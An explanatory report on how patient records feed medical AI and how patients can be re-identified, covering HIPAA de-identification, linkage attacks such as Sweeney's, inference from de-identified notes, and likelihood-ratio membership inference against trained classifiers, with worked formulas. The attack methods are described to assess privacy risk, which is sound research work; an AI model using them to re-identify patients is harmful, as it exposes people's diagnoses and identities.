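# Patient privacy, medical machine learning and the role of private technology companies

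## What happens to patient records when they are used to build and run medical AI?

Medical machine-learning systems find patterns in the records of past patients and apply them to new patients. To build one, a developer gathers many examples, such as chest scans that radiologists have labelled, and a training program adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the model's output fits the labels. Patient records are used as examples during training and as input each time a clinician runs the finished model on a patient.

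The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,600 medical devices that use AI, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Most analyse images. *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (Applied Radiation Oncology, 2026) put the imaging share at nearly 80% in December 2025. Most note-taking tools and general chatbots are not included because they do not count as medical devices.

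Patients notice little of this. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 16% said that a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care. Yet 81% of physicians in a 2026 American Medical Association survey use AI in their practices. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares the two surveys and notes that the physicians' figure is generous because it includes 9% who were not sure which uses their practice had adopted.

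Anna Reed, an invented patient, illustrates the route that records take. She is 54 and drives a school bus. In March 2024 she goes to a US hospital short of breath. The hospital scans her chest and tests her blood, and a doctor writes a note that mentions she has been drinking more since her divorce.

### The hospital's copy

The note and the blood results go into the hospital's electronic health record, a database that hospitals usually buy from a specialist vendor. The scan goes into a separate image archive. Either system may run on the hospital's own machines or on servers rented from a cloud host such as Google or Microsoft, so two or three organisations can hold Anna's record, with her name on it, before anyone considers using it for research.

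These organisations have different legal roles. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA covers identifiable health information held by hospitals, insurers and certain others, which it calls protected health information (PHI). A company that handles PHI for one of them under contract, such as a record vendor or cloud host, is a business associate. European and British law distinguish between the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. A company's role can change from one job to another. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) treats a hospital that deploys a model as the controller, and the model's developer as a processor or joint controller, depending on how far the developer shaped the training and design.

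### The research copy

So far everyone has used Anna's record only to treat her. Secondary use begins when somebody copies it for another purpose, such as research or training a model.

Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company that sells record software to hospitals, runs the largest such pool in the United States, called Cosmos. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation* (Howat, Martell and colleagues, 2026), written by Epic staff and clinicians from participating health systems, describes how Cosmos works. If Anna's hospital takes part, its system removes her name and other direct identifiers and sends the rest, encrypted, to Epic. It also sends a scrambled version of her patient ID so that Epic can link her chart to the one from a clinic she visited years ago. This copy still has exact dates and her postal code, but researchers can see only totals from it, with any count of ten or fewer masked.

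Epic then makes a more heavily altered copy. It moves all of Anna's dates forward by the same random amount, so the intervals between events stay the same. It also reduces her location to her state and adds statistical noise to some values. Researchers with special training can work on individual patients' rows in this version, but only inside Epic's computing environment, and they may not take rows out. By April 2025 Cosmos held 300 million patient records from 337 organisations. Each hospital chooses whether to join. Epic and the council that governs Cosmos do not require approval from a research ethics board, reasoning that users cannot re-identify anyone, though hospitals may set their own rules.

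*Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI* (Kukhareva, Gouripeddi and colleagues, 2026) identifies 23 national networks in the United States, including Cosmos. Public agencies and universities run some, record vendors run others, and commercial aggregators such as Optum and Truveta sell access to theirs. In most networks, identifiable data stay with the hospital or in the space its record vendor keeps for it, and outside researchers get a version with identifying details removed.

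A hospital can also keep the research copy in-house. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* describes a large British teaching hospital where a script removes identifiers from scans on its own server. Vendors' software runs on that server for testing, so the hospital can compare products without sending its archive to each company.

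### Names for a record without a name

The law defines "anonymous" more strictly than people often do when they use it for any record without a name. The rules that still apply to a record depend on which legal term describes it.

In American usage, de-identified data are records with enough identifying details removed to meet HIPAA's standard, after which HIPAA no longer applies to them. Pseudonymised data have a code in place of the name, and European law generally still treats them as personal because someone can reverse or link the code. European law counts data as anonymous only if no one can be identified from them by means reasonably likely to be used. This test is harder to meet than HIPAA's, and it depends partly on what other information the recipient has. The more heavily altered copy of Anna's chart could therefore fall outside HIPAA and still count as personal data in Europe.

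An incident at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York shows why removing names from patient records does not guarantee privacy. Stempniak reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that people there put imaging data into AI tools for research without patients' permission. The data did not include names or addresses, but they did include medical record numbers, dates of service and diagnoses. Outsiders can't identify a patient from a record number alone, but anyone with access to the hospital's index can use it to look up the patient in seconds. Weill Cornell found no evidence of misuse, suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted.

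### What developers build

What happens to Anna's record in training depends on the kind of system.

A diagnostic classifier is trained on thousands of patient scans, each paired with a label such as "blood clot in the lung". It can then take a new scan and return a score for each finding it covers. The developer may train it on its own machines or on a cloud host's. *Enhancing healthcare outcome with scalable processing and predictive analytics* describes the process on Google's services. Developers query the records from a database, clean them, stage the files in cloud storage, train the model, and retrain it later if incoming patients start to differ from past ones. In this arrangement, the cloud host stores the training copy of the records even if it has no say in how they are used.

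Models of whole patient histories use far more of the chart. Epic's staff built one on Cosmos with Microsoft Research. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) reports training it on data from 118 million patients. Its larger successor, described in *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026), has 4.3 billion weights and was trained on data from 172 million patients. Both are clinical foundation models, meaning large models that developers train once on many patients' data and then apply to many tasks.

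The method resembles that of a language model, with medical events in place of words. Software turns Anna's chart into a sequence of codes. Low-dose aspirin becomes three codes in a row, a blood result becomes a code for the test and one of 30 ranges, and the scan becomes a procedure code. The sequence leaves out the image and the wording of the doctor's note. The average patient's chart comes to about 1,685 codes. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next code and the program corrects its weights. To make a forecast, a researcher feeds in a patient's history and has the model generate many possible futures, one event at a time. If the patient dies within the year in 6 of 60 simulated futures, the estimated risk of death is 10%.

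Nagarathnam and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.799 for predicting which adults would return to hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.719 for a model built only for that task. (AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.) All of these results come from historical records, and the researchers write that several gaps remain before routine clinical use. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) lists several models similar to Epic's, including Delphi-2M, which models more than 1,000 diseases.

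Language models trained on notes do take in the doctor's prose. They learn to continue text, and hospitals use them to draft summaries and discharge letters. Their training set can include Anna's drinking and her divorce, which her chart records only in the notes, along with any name that the removal step missed.

Note-taking tools start even earlier, by recording the consultation, transcribing it and drafting the note. The vendor's software therefore handles everything said in the room, including what the doctor would have left out of the note. Chatbots can get records directly from patients. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* announced that US users could connect their medical records and Apple Health data to the company's chatbot. If Anna does this, the company receives her record on her instruction, and her hospital's contracts don't affect what happens to it afterwards.

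### Release, and the next patient

A trained model can be shared in places where its training data could not. Tonekaboni and colleagues distinguish local deployment, in which a copy of the model runs inside a health system's secure environment, from public release, in which outsiders use the model through a website or programming interface or download its weights. Someone who downloads the weights can probe or alter them indefinitely, and the developer cannot take them back. By contrast, according to Waxler and colleagues, Epic gives access to Cosmos data and the applications built on it only to health systems that contribute data. This limits who can probe the models and gives hospitals a reason to contribute records.

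Many models are never used in patient care. Kukhareva and colleagues found that only four of 34 published algorithms built on the national networks had been reported as deployed or tested prospectively in real care, though others may have gone into use after publication.

Once a model is in use, it needs the records of new patients. Suppose a hospital buys the classifier that Anna's scan helped to train and runs it on a man named Ben. His scan stays in the hospital if the software is installed there, but a cloud service sends it to servers that the vendor owns or rents. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* tells clinics to ask where the servers are, because some laws forbid the data from leaving the country. The vendor may also want to keep Ben's scan to improve the next version, and if the contract allows it, his scan will be used as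 Anna's was.

### Four kinds of harm

"Privacy" covers several different injuries here, and a safeguard against one may do nothing for another.

The most familiar risk is exposure to a stranger. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*, 2026). Exposure can also come from the model itself. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a hospital's note-drafting model, trained on letters that still had names in them, completes one patient's discharge note with another patient's name and a telephone number. They acknowledge that an ordinary data breach is often an easier way to get the same information.

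A patient can also object to a use that exposes none of their information. Anna may be glad to help lung research and still not want her record to train a commercial product. A class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio makes a similar complaint, which even perfect encryption would not address. The suit alleges that the hospital let Abridge, the vendor of its note-taking tool, take recordings of patients' conversations offsite to improve Abridge's products, according to Van Alstin in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*.

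Patients can also face discrimination based on an inference. Alcohol use disorder is one of the conditions that Epic's model forecasts two years ahead. If Anna's employer could get such a forecast about her, she might lose her job over something that had not happened and might never happen. This could occur without anyone leaking her record, and even if she was not in the training data. Rahimian, Panny and Joshi (2026), in *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare*, give a hypothetical insurance example. A heart patient has an extra 2% risk of a stroke that would cost $30,000, so an insurer who learns of it adds $600 to the premium. Such worries are old in medical ethics. Corfmat, Martineau and Régis (2025), in *High-reward, high-risk technologies?*, list lost insurance and lost employment among the reasons for medical confidentiality, and add that patients who doubt it tell their doctors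 less.

The remaining harm is loss of control, which can occur even when no records have leaked and nobody has suffered discrimination. Decisions about the records move to a company that neither the patient nor, in practice, the hospital can direct.

### Murdoch's argument

Blake Murdoch, a health-law researcher at the University of Alberta, gave an early and clear account of the problem in *Privacy and artificial intelligence* (Murdoch, 2021), which centres on this loss of control. One of the paper's two concerns is corporate custody of patient data. Medical AI often begins in universities but tends to end up with private companies, which need large amounts of patient data and may profit from using it in new ways. Murdoch's main example is DeepMind, a Google-owned AI company that worked with the Royal Free hospital trust in London on an app for managing kidney injury. Google later took direct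 control of the app, and in Murdoch's reading this moved control over the stored patient data from Britain to the United States.

The other worry was that algorithms could re-identify patients, as they had already done in several studies of supposedly anonymous records. Each worry makes the other worse, because a hospital that gives a company "anonymised" data relies on the anonymisation holding, and if it fails, the company has identifiable records that no one meant it to have. Murdoch wanted patient data to stay in the jurisdiction they came from, with few exceptions, and wanted companies to ask patients again for each new use where possible and to make withdrawal easy.

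The article bases its argument on other people's findings and includes no new measurements, and Murdoch conceded that criminals might not yet be using such methods widely. It appeared in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and its examples of medical AI were image classifiers, such as a detector for diabetic eye disease. Murdoch focused on protecting the dataset, but if a model can reproduce parts of its training data, a company could delete every record it received and still hold fragments of some of them in the model's weights. If Anna changes her mind after training, the hospital can leave her chart out of the next dataset, but Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that removing its influence from an existing model is difficult.

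## Can patients be identified after their names are removed?

Murdoch also worried that algorithms could identify patients from their records even after a hospital had removed the names. Algorithms can sometimes do this, and how often they succeed depends mostly on what remains in the record and what the attacker already knows about the patient.

### HIPAA's two routes

A US hospital can de-identify PHI in two ways. Under Safe Harbor, it removes 18 kinds of identifier that relate to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, telephone numbers, Social Security numbers and medical record numbers. The hospital can keep only the year from a date, and it must group all ages over 89 as 90 or older. It must remove location details more specific than the state, but it can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code (the US postcode) if more than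 20,000 people live in the area they cover.

The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could identify the patient from the remaining information. The US health department, HHS, interprets this condition narrowly in its guidance. A hospital fails to meet it if it knowingly leaves in a patient's occupation as "former president of the State University". Having read studies about re-identification does not by itself count as actual knowledge, because HHS does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills.

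The alternative to Safe Harbor is Expert Determination. Someone with statistical training estimates the risk that the expected recipient could identify a patient from the data and other reasonably available information, and documents that this risk is "very small". HHS sets no number for "very small" and doesn't require the expert to have a particular degree. The expert can keep some details that Safe Harbor forbids if other changes, such as deleting values, widening them into ranges or altering them slightly, lower the risk. Some experts put an expiry date on their finding because better computers and public data sources could make patients easier to identify.

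An expert can also test a dataset by trying to identify patients in it. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes such a test on insurance claims prepared for a public competition, the Heritage Health Prize. An independent programmer wrote software that picked a patient at random, took some background facts about that person and searched the competition data for a match. The team ran it 10,000 times and used the average success rate to estimate the risk.

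HHS acknowledges that both methods leave some risk of patients being identified. Even so, a hospital that has used either one does not have to make the recipient promise not to identify the patients.

### How a linkage attack works

In a linkage attack, someone joins a record without a name to another source that has names. HHS lists three conditions for success. The record must stand out from the others, a source with names must exist, and the two must share details that allow the attacker to join them. (Attacks on a trained model need no copy of the records and work differently.)

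El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) recount the best-known case, from the 1990s, in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. A Massachusetts agency, the Group Insurance Commission, released claims data on 135,000 patients without their names. The researcher Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20. Both files contained date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code, which Sweeney used to find the hospital record of the state's governor, William Weld.

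A patient's postcode, date of birth and sex can be enough to identify them. Suppose 25,000 people live in a postcode area. With 365 birthdays, 80 years of birth and two sexes, there are 58,400 possible combinations, more than twice the number of residents. If every combination were equally likely, the chance that none of the other 24,999 residents shared a given person's combination would be (1 − 1/58,400)^24,999, or about 65%. Anyone with a complete voter list could therefore name about 65% of residents from these three facts.

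Safe Harbor reduces a full birth date to the year and a five-digit ZIP code to its first three digits. In an area of 20,000 people, birth year and sex give only 160 combinations, each shared by 125 people if the population is spread evenly. An attacker who knew that a patient was in the data would still have to rule out 124 others. Real populations are less even, but the estimates that HHS cites also show that reducing the details makes far fewer people unique. Full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code are together unique for more than half of US residents, while birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code are unique for about 0.04%, which is still more than 100,000 people.

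### When a match is probably right

Defenders of de-identified data have argued that an attacker can never be sure of a match, because most released datasets cover only part of the population. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) illustrates this argument with a hypothetical insurer that publishes records on 1% of its 100,000 customers in California. An employer finds a record that matches an employee's birth date, sex and ZIP code, and the insurer replies that it could belong to any of the other 99,000 customers.

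Rocher and colleagues built a model to estimate how likely such a match is to be correct. It uses the same formula as the postcode example, but learns from the data how common each combination is instead of assuming that people are evenly spread. They tested it on 210 populations drawn from census and survey data. When they trained it on a 1% sample, only about 7% of the records that it rated more than 95% likely to be unique turned out not to be. An attacker with such a model can therefore tell which matches are likely to be correct, even in a small sample.

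The model estimated a 58% chance that Governor Weld was unique. Sweeney could also have picked him by luck from a few people who shared his details, so the chance of a correct match was higher, at 77%. If the file had also listed his five children, that chance would have been 99.8%.

The paper's best-known figure is that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans. The underlying calculation estimates how many people in Massachusetts have a unique combination of those attributes. The study did not identify anyone by name, and an attacker would need to already know all 15 facts about a target. The figure is a good reason not to release many demographic details together, but it is a poor guide to the risk in a file that has only birth year, sex and state.

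### The activity-tracker study

Murdoch's most striking evidence was that an algorithm had re-identified 85.6% of adults and 69.8% of children in a physical activity study, even though the data contained no protected health information. The figures are accurate and come from *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018), but that paper assumed an attacker who started with a great deal of information.

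Na and colleagues used recordings from motion sensors that 14,451 people had worn on the hip in two national health surveys. They imagined an employer with a wellness programme trying to identify its employees in health records. The employer already has their names, activity data, age, sex, education, income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. A healthcare organisation gives it health records that lack names but include the same demographic and activity data. To simulate this, the researchers trained algorithms on each person's data from Monday to Wednesday, then tested whether the algorithms could identify the same person from Thursday's and Friday's data.

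| Information used (2003–04 survey) | Adults matched | Children matched |
|---|---|---|
| Six demographic details only | 81.2% | 61.6% |
| Activity only, random forest | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Both, linear support vector machine | 85.6% | 69.8% |
| Both, random forest | 94.9% | 87.4% |

Murdoch's figures are for the linear support vector machine, which performed worse than the random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees. Both algorithms relied mostly on demographic details. When the researchers limited these details to age and sex, the random forest matched only 32.0% of adults.

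The algorithms also had to choose among only 4,720 adults, all of whom were in both files. As Na and colleagues say, that is a fair model of a medium-sized employer, but a stranger searching a whole state would find many people with the same six details. The study still shows a gap in Safe Harbor. Education, income, race and country of birth are not among its 18 identifiers, so a hospital can remove all 18 and still release a file that an employer could match to its staff.

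### Faces in scans

A head scan would show Anna's face, although her chest scan does not. CT and MRI machines record the skin as well as the brain, and software can use this data to reconstruct a face and compare it with photographs online. Deleting the name from the file leaves the face in the scan, so the hospital has to blur it or cut it away as well. Safe Harbor's list includes full-face photographs "and any comparable images", which arguably covers such a reconstruction.

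A related attack uses a photograph to find a person's genome. The attacker predicts traits from the face and searches for DNA that fits them. In *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images*, few of the top-ranked matches were correct, even when the researchers used people's true traits instead of predicted ones. This is only mildly reassuring about head scans, because there the attacker compares one face directly with another.

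### Doctors' notes

Identifiers are harder to remove from notes than from tables because they can appear anywhere in the text. In tests, the best automated tools find about 97% to 99% of identifiers (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*). But a tool can do much worse on notes from another hospital. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in one set of nursing notes, where simpler dictionary-based tools found 97%.

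Even the good scores may overstate how well the tools work, because researchers score them against notes in which people have marked the identifiers, and people miss some too. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026) reports that a language model with instructions written for the institution caught some of the identifiers people had missed. One precaution is to replace real names with invented ones instead of blanks, so that a reader can't tell a missed name from an invented one.

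A patient can still be recognisable from a note after every name has been removed. Ford and colleagues give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. Anna's note says that she drives a school bus and has been drinking more since her divorce. A colleague might recognise her from these details, none of which are on Safe Harbor's list. HHS accepts that notes about a patient's life may readily identify them, but a hospital must remove such details only if it has actual knowledge that they could identify the patient.

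In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the remaining text reveals about patients. They used Philter, a standard tool, to remove identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital. They trained a language model to guess six things from each note: the patient's sex, borough, insurance type and neighbourhood income level, and the note's year and month. In the simulated attack, the attacker finds everyone in a patient database who fits the guesses and picks one at random. If all the guesses are right and 300 people fit, the chance of picking the right patient is 1 in 300.

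The model predicted patients' sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. It predicted their borough with an AUC of 0.78 from notes with identifiers removed, compared with 0.83 from the original notes, so removing identifiers had hidden little about where patients lived. The diagnosis alone gave an AUC of 0.59. The most successful version of the attack had a 0.34% chance of picking the right patient, or about 1 in 300. That was 37 times the best rate for an attacker who guessed the most common answers.

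Some of the study's assumptions make the attack look easier than it would be. The attacker has a database of the whole patient population and thousands of correctly labelled notes, though 1,000 were enough to beat chance. The database must also show when each note was written, which a voter list would not. Other assumptions make the attack look harder. The language model was small and dated from 2018, and the attacker chose at random among the people who matched. Jiang and colleagues did not test a much larger model that could search the web and social media, but they expect it would do better, which seems likely.

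### Does the reassuring evidence still hold?

The main argument for de-identification is that most successful attacks used data that had not been properly de-identified. El Emam and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2010 and found 14 attacks, six of them on health data. On average, the attackers identified 34% of the health records, but several of the studies were small and the confidence interval ran from 0% to 74%. Only one of the six attacks used data that met a HIPAA standard. In that test, which HHS commissioned, researchers correctly identified two of 15,000 people, or 0.013%. The Weld attack would have failed against Safe Harbor data, which contain neither full birth dates nor five-digit ZIP codes.

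El Emam and colleagues called the evidence insufficient to prove de-identification safe and recommended contracts that forbid re-identification. All four had a stake in the question because they did paid consulting on de-identification. A 2015 correction added that El Emam had founded a company, Privacy Analytics.

Data that comply with Safe Harbor no longer have a record of withstanding every attack. Na and colleagues used only information that Safe Harbor allows. The software company IntuitionLabs cites a field study in which Sweeney correctly named 25% of the participants in a Safe Harbor dataset. Jiang and colleagues' best re-identification rate was about 25 times the rate in the HHS test, although their attacker had more information. But these studies don't show that an outsider with only public sources could name thousands of patients.

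There is little evidence of actual harm. Ford and colleagues know of no patient who has been re-identified or harmed through the sharing of British health data. They also cite a US study that found no such case after breaches of more than 90 million health records, but most of those records came from hospitals' internal servers or emails, and a thief doesn't need to re-identify a record that still includes the patient's name. People who re-identify patients for gain also have little reason to disclose it. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes a case that did become public, in which a Canadian broadcaster obtained a government database of drug side effects, matched one record to the obituary of a 26-year-old woman, contacted her family and used her case in a story.

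Ford and colleagues still argue that researchers should get more access to notes, provided they read them inside a secure environment. They reason that a patient could be identified there only if the removal tool missed a name and a reader who had passed the vetting with bad intentions recognised it as real. They put the combined chance close to zero. Jiang and colleagues' method weakens this calculation because it doesn't depend on a missed name. However, the attacker would still need to bring in a second file with names, which a secure environment is designed to prevent. That protection depends on controlling access, so it is lost when a hospital sends de-identified notes to a company's own servers. HIPAA allows hospitals to do this without any contract on re-identification.

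## Can a diagnostic model reveal whose records trained it?

The attacks described so far require a copy of the records. Suppose Anna's hospital instead shares only a trained model, such as the lung-clot classifier that her scan helped to train. The classifier returns only a score for each scan, but its scores can sometimes show whether Anna's scan was one of its training examples. Researchers call a test for this a membership inference attack. The attacker submits a record as an ordinary user would and looks at the score.

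### How the test works

A model tends to be slightly more confident about records it trained on than about new ones, because training adjusted its weights to fit the training records. If the classifier gives Anna's scan a 99% chance of showing a clot, and the scan does show one, the high confidence might mean that the scan was in the training data or that the clot is large and easy to spot.

To separate these explanations, the attacker trains reference models on similar data, some with Anna's scan and some without, and records how confident each group is about the scan. The attacker then calculates how likely the real classifier's confidence would be in each group. This is called a likelihood-ratio attack because it compares the two likelihoods.

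The calculation converts each confidence p to ln(p/(1−p)), which spreads out values close to 100% and makes their distribution roughly normal. Suppose the reference models trained without Anna's scan average 2 on this scale (88% confidence) and those trained with it average 5 (99.3%), with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The classifier's 99% confidence converts to 4.6, a value about 27 times as likely to come from a model trained on her scan as from one trained without it.

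Anna's exposure depends on how much the two distributions overlap. To measure this, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, calculated an AUC for each record. Here the AUC is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. For two normal distributions,

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for models trained on the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are those for the other models, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 3 between the means and standard deviations of 1, as in Anna's case, the AUC is Φ(3/√2), or about 0.98. With a gap of 0.1 it is Φ(0.1/√2), or about 0.53, which is barely better than guessing.

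Earlier studies mostly reported one figure for a whole dataset, which can hide patients like Anna. If 1% of patients have an AUC of 0.98 and the rest have 0.50, the average is 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.50, or about 0.505. A developer who saw only that number would think the model safe. Yet in a dataset of 60,000 patients, the attack would work almost perfectly on 600 of them. (Researchers usually pool all the patients' scores instead of averaging their AUCs, but the exposed patients get lost in much the same way.)

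### Testing patients one at a time

Knolle and colleagues used seven public datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of skin photographs, retinal images, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. The smallest had 16,523 images and the largest had 418,007 emergency records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that every patient was in the training data of half the models. They scored each patient by the highest AUC among that patient's records, because confirming that one record was in the training data is enough to confirm that the patient was.

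They also took precautions against overfitting, a well-known cause of this kind of leak. An overfitted model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The models diagnosed nearly as well as published ones, but they were small, with about 1.5 million weights, and most worked on images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

For the datasets as wholes, the attack did little better than guessing. For a small number of patients it succeeded almost every time.

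The number of exposed patients rose steeply with the size of the model. In the skin dataset, no patient scored 0.95 or higher with the smallest network, but 1 in 10,000 did with a larger network of the same type and 1 in 1,000 did with a vision transformer, a newer and much larger design. The share rose to 1 in 10 with a transformer that took 128-by-128-pixel images.

The larger models also diagnosed skin disease much better. Knolle and colleagues argue that some trade-off between privacy and accuracy is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases, because a model has to fit unusual cases closely to recognise similar ones later.

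The 1 in 10 figure probably shouldn't be applied to other models. The skin dataset is small and has no patient identifiers, so the researchers counted each image as a separate patient. They also trained the large networks with settings tuned for the small one, which may have made the large ones fit their training data more closely than necessary. In the much larger Stanford chest X-ray dataset, exposure also rose with model size but stayed lower, and the transformers diagnosed less well than the older networks.

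An auditor can train 200 models to measure a patient's exposure, but an attacker has only one finished model to work with. Knolle and colleagues therefore also attacked two ready-made chest X-ray models from a public software library, one trained on Stanford's scans and the other on scans from a Boston hospital. They trained no models for this attack, which ran on ordinary computer hardware and used a third model from the same library, trained on another hospital's scans, for comparison. In tests on 25,000 scans from each hospital, the attack had an AUC of 0.61 against the Stanford model and 0.65 against the Boston one.

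These are averages over all patients, so some individuals may have been much more exposed. But the attack may also have picked up differences between the hospitals. Each model's training scans all came from one hospital and the comparison scans all from the other, and a model may be more confident about images from the scanners it trained on. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and note that a real attacker would probably face one too.

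### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues also compared patients in the 1% of records with the highest AUCs with those in the whole dataset, and found that several groups were overrepresented. In the emergency records, that 1% had a larger share of Black patients, patients with cancer and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

| Type of record | Excess among the most exposed 1% | Chance that such a record is in that 1% |
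|---|---|---|
| Emergency, patient on Medicaid | +126% | 2.3% |
| Emergency, Black patient | +31% | 1.3% |
| Emergency, patient with cancer | +18% | 1.2% |
| Mammogram, extremely dense breasts | +755% | 8.6% |
| Mammogram, finding suspicious for cancer | +1,179% | 12.8% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. An average record has a 1% chance of being in the most exposed 1%, so an excess of 126% raises the chance for a Medicaid patient's record to about 2.3%. The differences are much larger for mammograms. The researchers trained those models only to assess breast density, without labels for suspicious findings, yet images with such findings were far more exposed.

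Most of the over-represented groups made up less than a fifth of their dataset. A model trained on few examples of a given kind of patient has less to generalise from, so each example can have more effect on its weights. But the correlation between group size and exposure was weak to moderate, so group size explains only part of the pattern. Knolle and colleagues worry about a vicious circle in which patients from minority groups become less willing to contribute records, making those groups even smaller in future datasets.

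Researchers have also asked whether a patient's demographic traits cause the exposure. Chest X-ray models can often infer a patient's sex, age and race from the image, so the patients whose traits show most clearly might be the easiest to detect. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested this on two public chest X-ray datasets. They trained 200 small classifiers at a time on the output of existing image models, which turn each scan into a list of numbers.

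How easily an attacker could tell that a patient's records had trained the model was almost unrelated to how clearly the patient's sex, race or age could be inferred from the numbers. When Askari and Golnari removed most of the demographic information that a simple model could extract, the classifiers wrongly called younger patients healthy less often, but the attack worked as well as before. Correcting a model's bias in this way may therefore not make it more private.

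The most exposed patients tended to have several findings at once, rare findings, or unusual scans. But the traits that Askari and Golnari measured left most of the differences in exposure between patients unexplained, so a hospital couldn't reliably identify its exposed patients by looking for unusual scans. The result fits with Knolle and colleagues' if patients in small groups are more exposed because their records are unusual, though neither study proves this.

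### How reliable are the scores?

The scores in Knolle and colleagues' study may be somewhat too high. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that when all the models are trained on random subsets of one dataset, the subsets overlap, so the models are more alike than if each had trained on new patients. The models' confidence therefore varies less, which lowers the denominator in the AUC formula and raises the result.

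When each model trains on half the data, as in Knolle and colleagues' study, the simplest correction multiplies the fraction inside Φ by √0.5. That would reduce an AUC of 0.98 to about 0.93, and one of 0.95 to about 0.88, so an attack on these patients would still work far better than guessing. The correction is too large if some of the variation comes from randomness in training itself, so the right figure probably lies between the corrected and uncorrected values.

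Chance does not explain the high scores either. When Askari and Golnari shuffled the list of which patients had trained which models, 99% of patients scored below about 0.61. But they also found that using a patient's highest score exaggerates the effect of having many scans, since the highest of ten scores tends to be higher than the highest of two. The figures for Medicaid, Black and cancer patients avoid this problem because Knolle and colleagues calculated them from individual records.

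Askari and Golnari's results also suggest that developers could avoid some of the exposure without losing accuracy. In one test on Stanford's chest X-rays, they trained a two-layer classifier with 30 passes through the data. The attack had an AUC of 0.907 over all patients, and almost 60% of patients scored 0.9 or higher. With only five passes, the AUC fell to 0.694, about the same as for a simpler one-layer classifier. All three versions diagnosed about equally well. On another dataset, shortening the training lowered one image model's diagnostic AUC by about 0.02. Part of the leakage in these tests therefore came from training for longer than necessary, though Knolle and colleagues may be right that recognising rare diseases involves some loss of privacy.

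### When membership matters

A successful attack shows only that a record was in the training data. Whether this harms the patient depends on how the developer chose the records. Ben Glocker, one of Knolle's co-authors, explains in an Imperial College London article by Ntumba that membership may reveal little if the model was trained on a broad population. But if everyone in the training data had the same disease, membership reveals a diagnosis.

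Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. The blood results alone don't show that someone has cancer, but an attacker who has a person's results and can tell that the model was trained on them learns that this person had cancer. Membership in the training data of Anna's classifier might show only that she once had a chest scan at a particular hospital, and an attacker who has her scan probably knows that already.

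*Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, describes a hypothetical harm. A cancer patient allows researchers to use their data and later recovers. Years afterwards, an attacker finds that a tumour model was trained on the patient's data. The information reaches an insurer, which charges the patient more without explaining why.

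Membership in the training data would reveal much less for Epic's models of patient histories, which were trained on patients with every kind of condition. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership in such a model is not in itself a privacy risk, especially if the training data were de-identified. It proposes looking at how much an attacker must already know to get a positive result. If the attacker must supply most of a patient's history, there may be little left to learn. The risk is much greater if the attack works from a few facts, or if one of those facts is a diagnosis only this patient has.

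### What the attacker needs

According to TUM, an attacker needs access to the model, a record of the person they want to test, and reference models that use the same type of data. Reference models are becoming easier to get. Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and their attack on the public X-ray models required no training.

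The person's record is usually the harder part to obtain. For a scan, the attacker needs the image and must know or guess the correct diagnosis, because the attack measures the model's confidence in that diagnosis. An attacker who stole Anna's scan from the hospital might well have taken her name and the radiologist's report with it.

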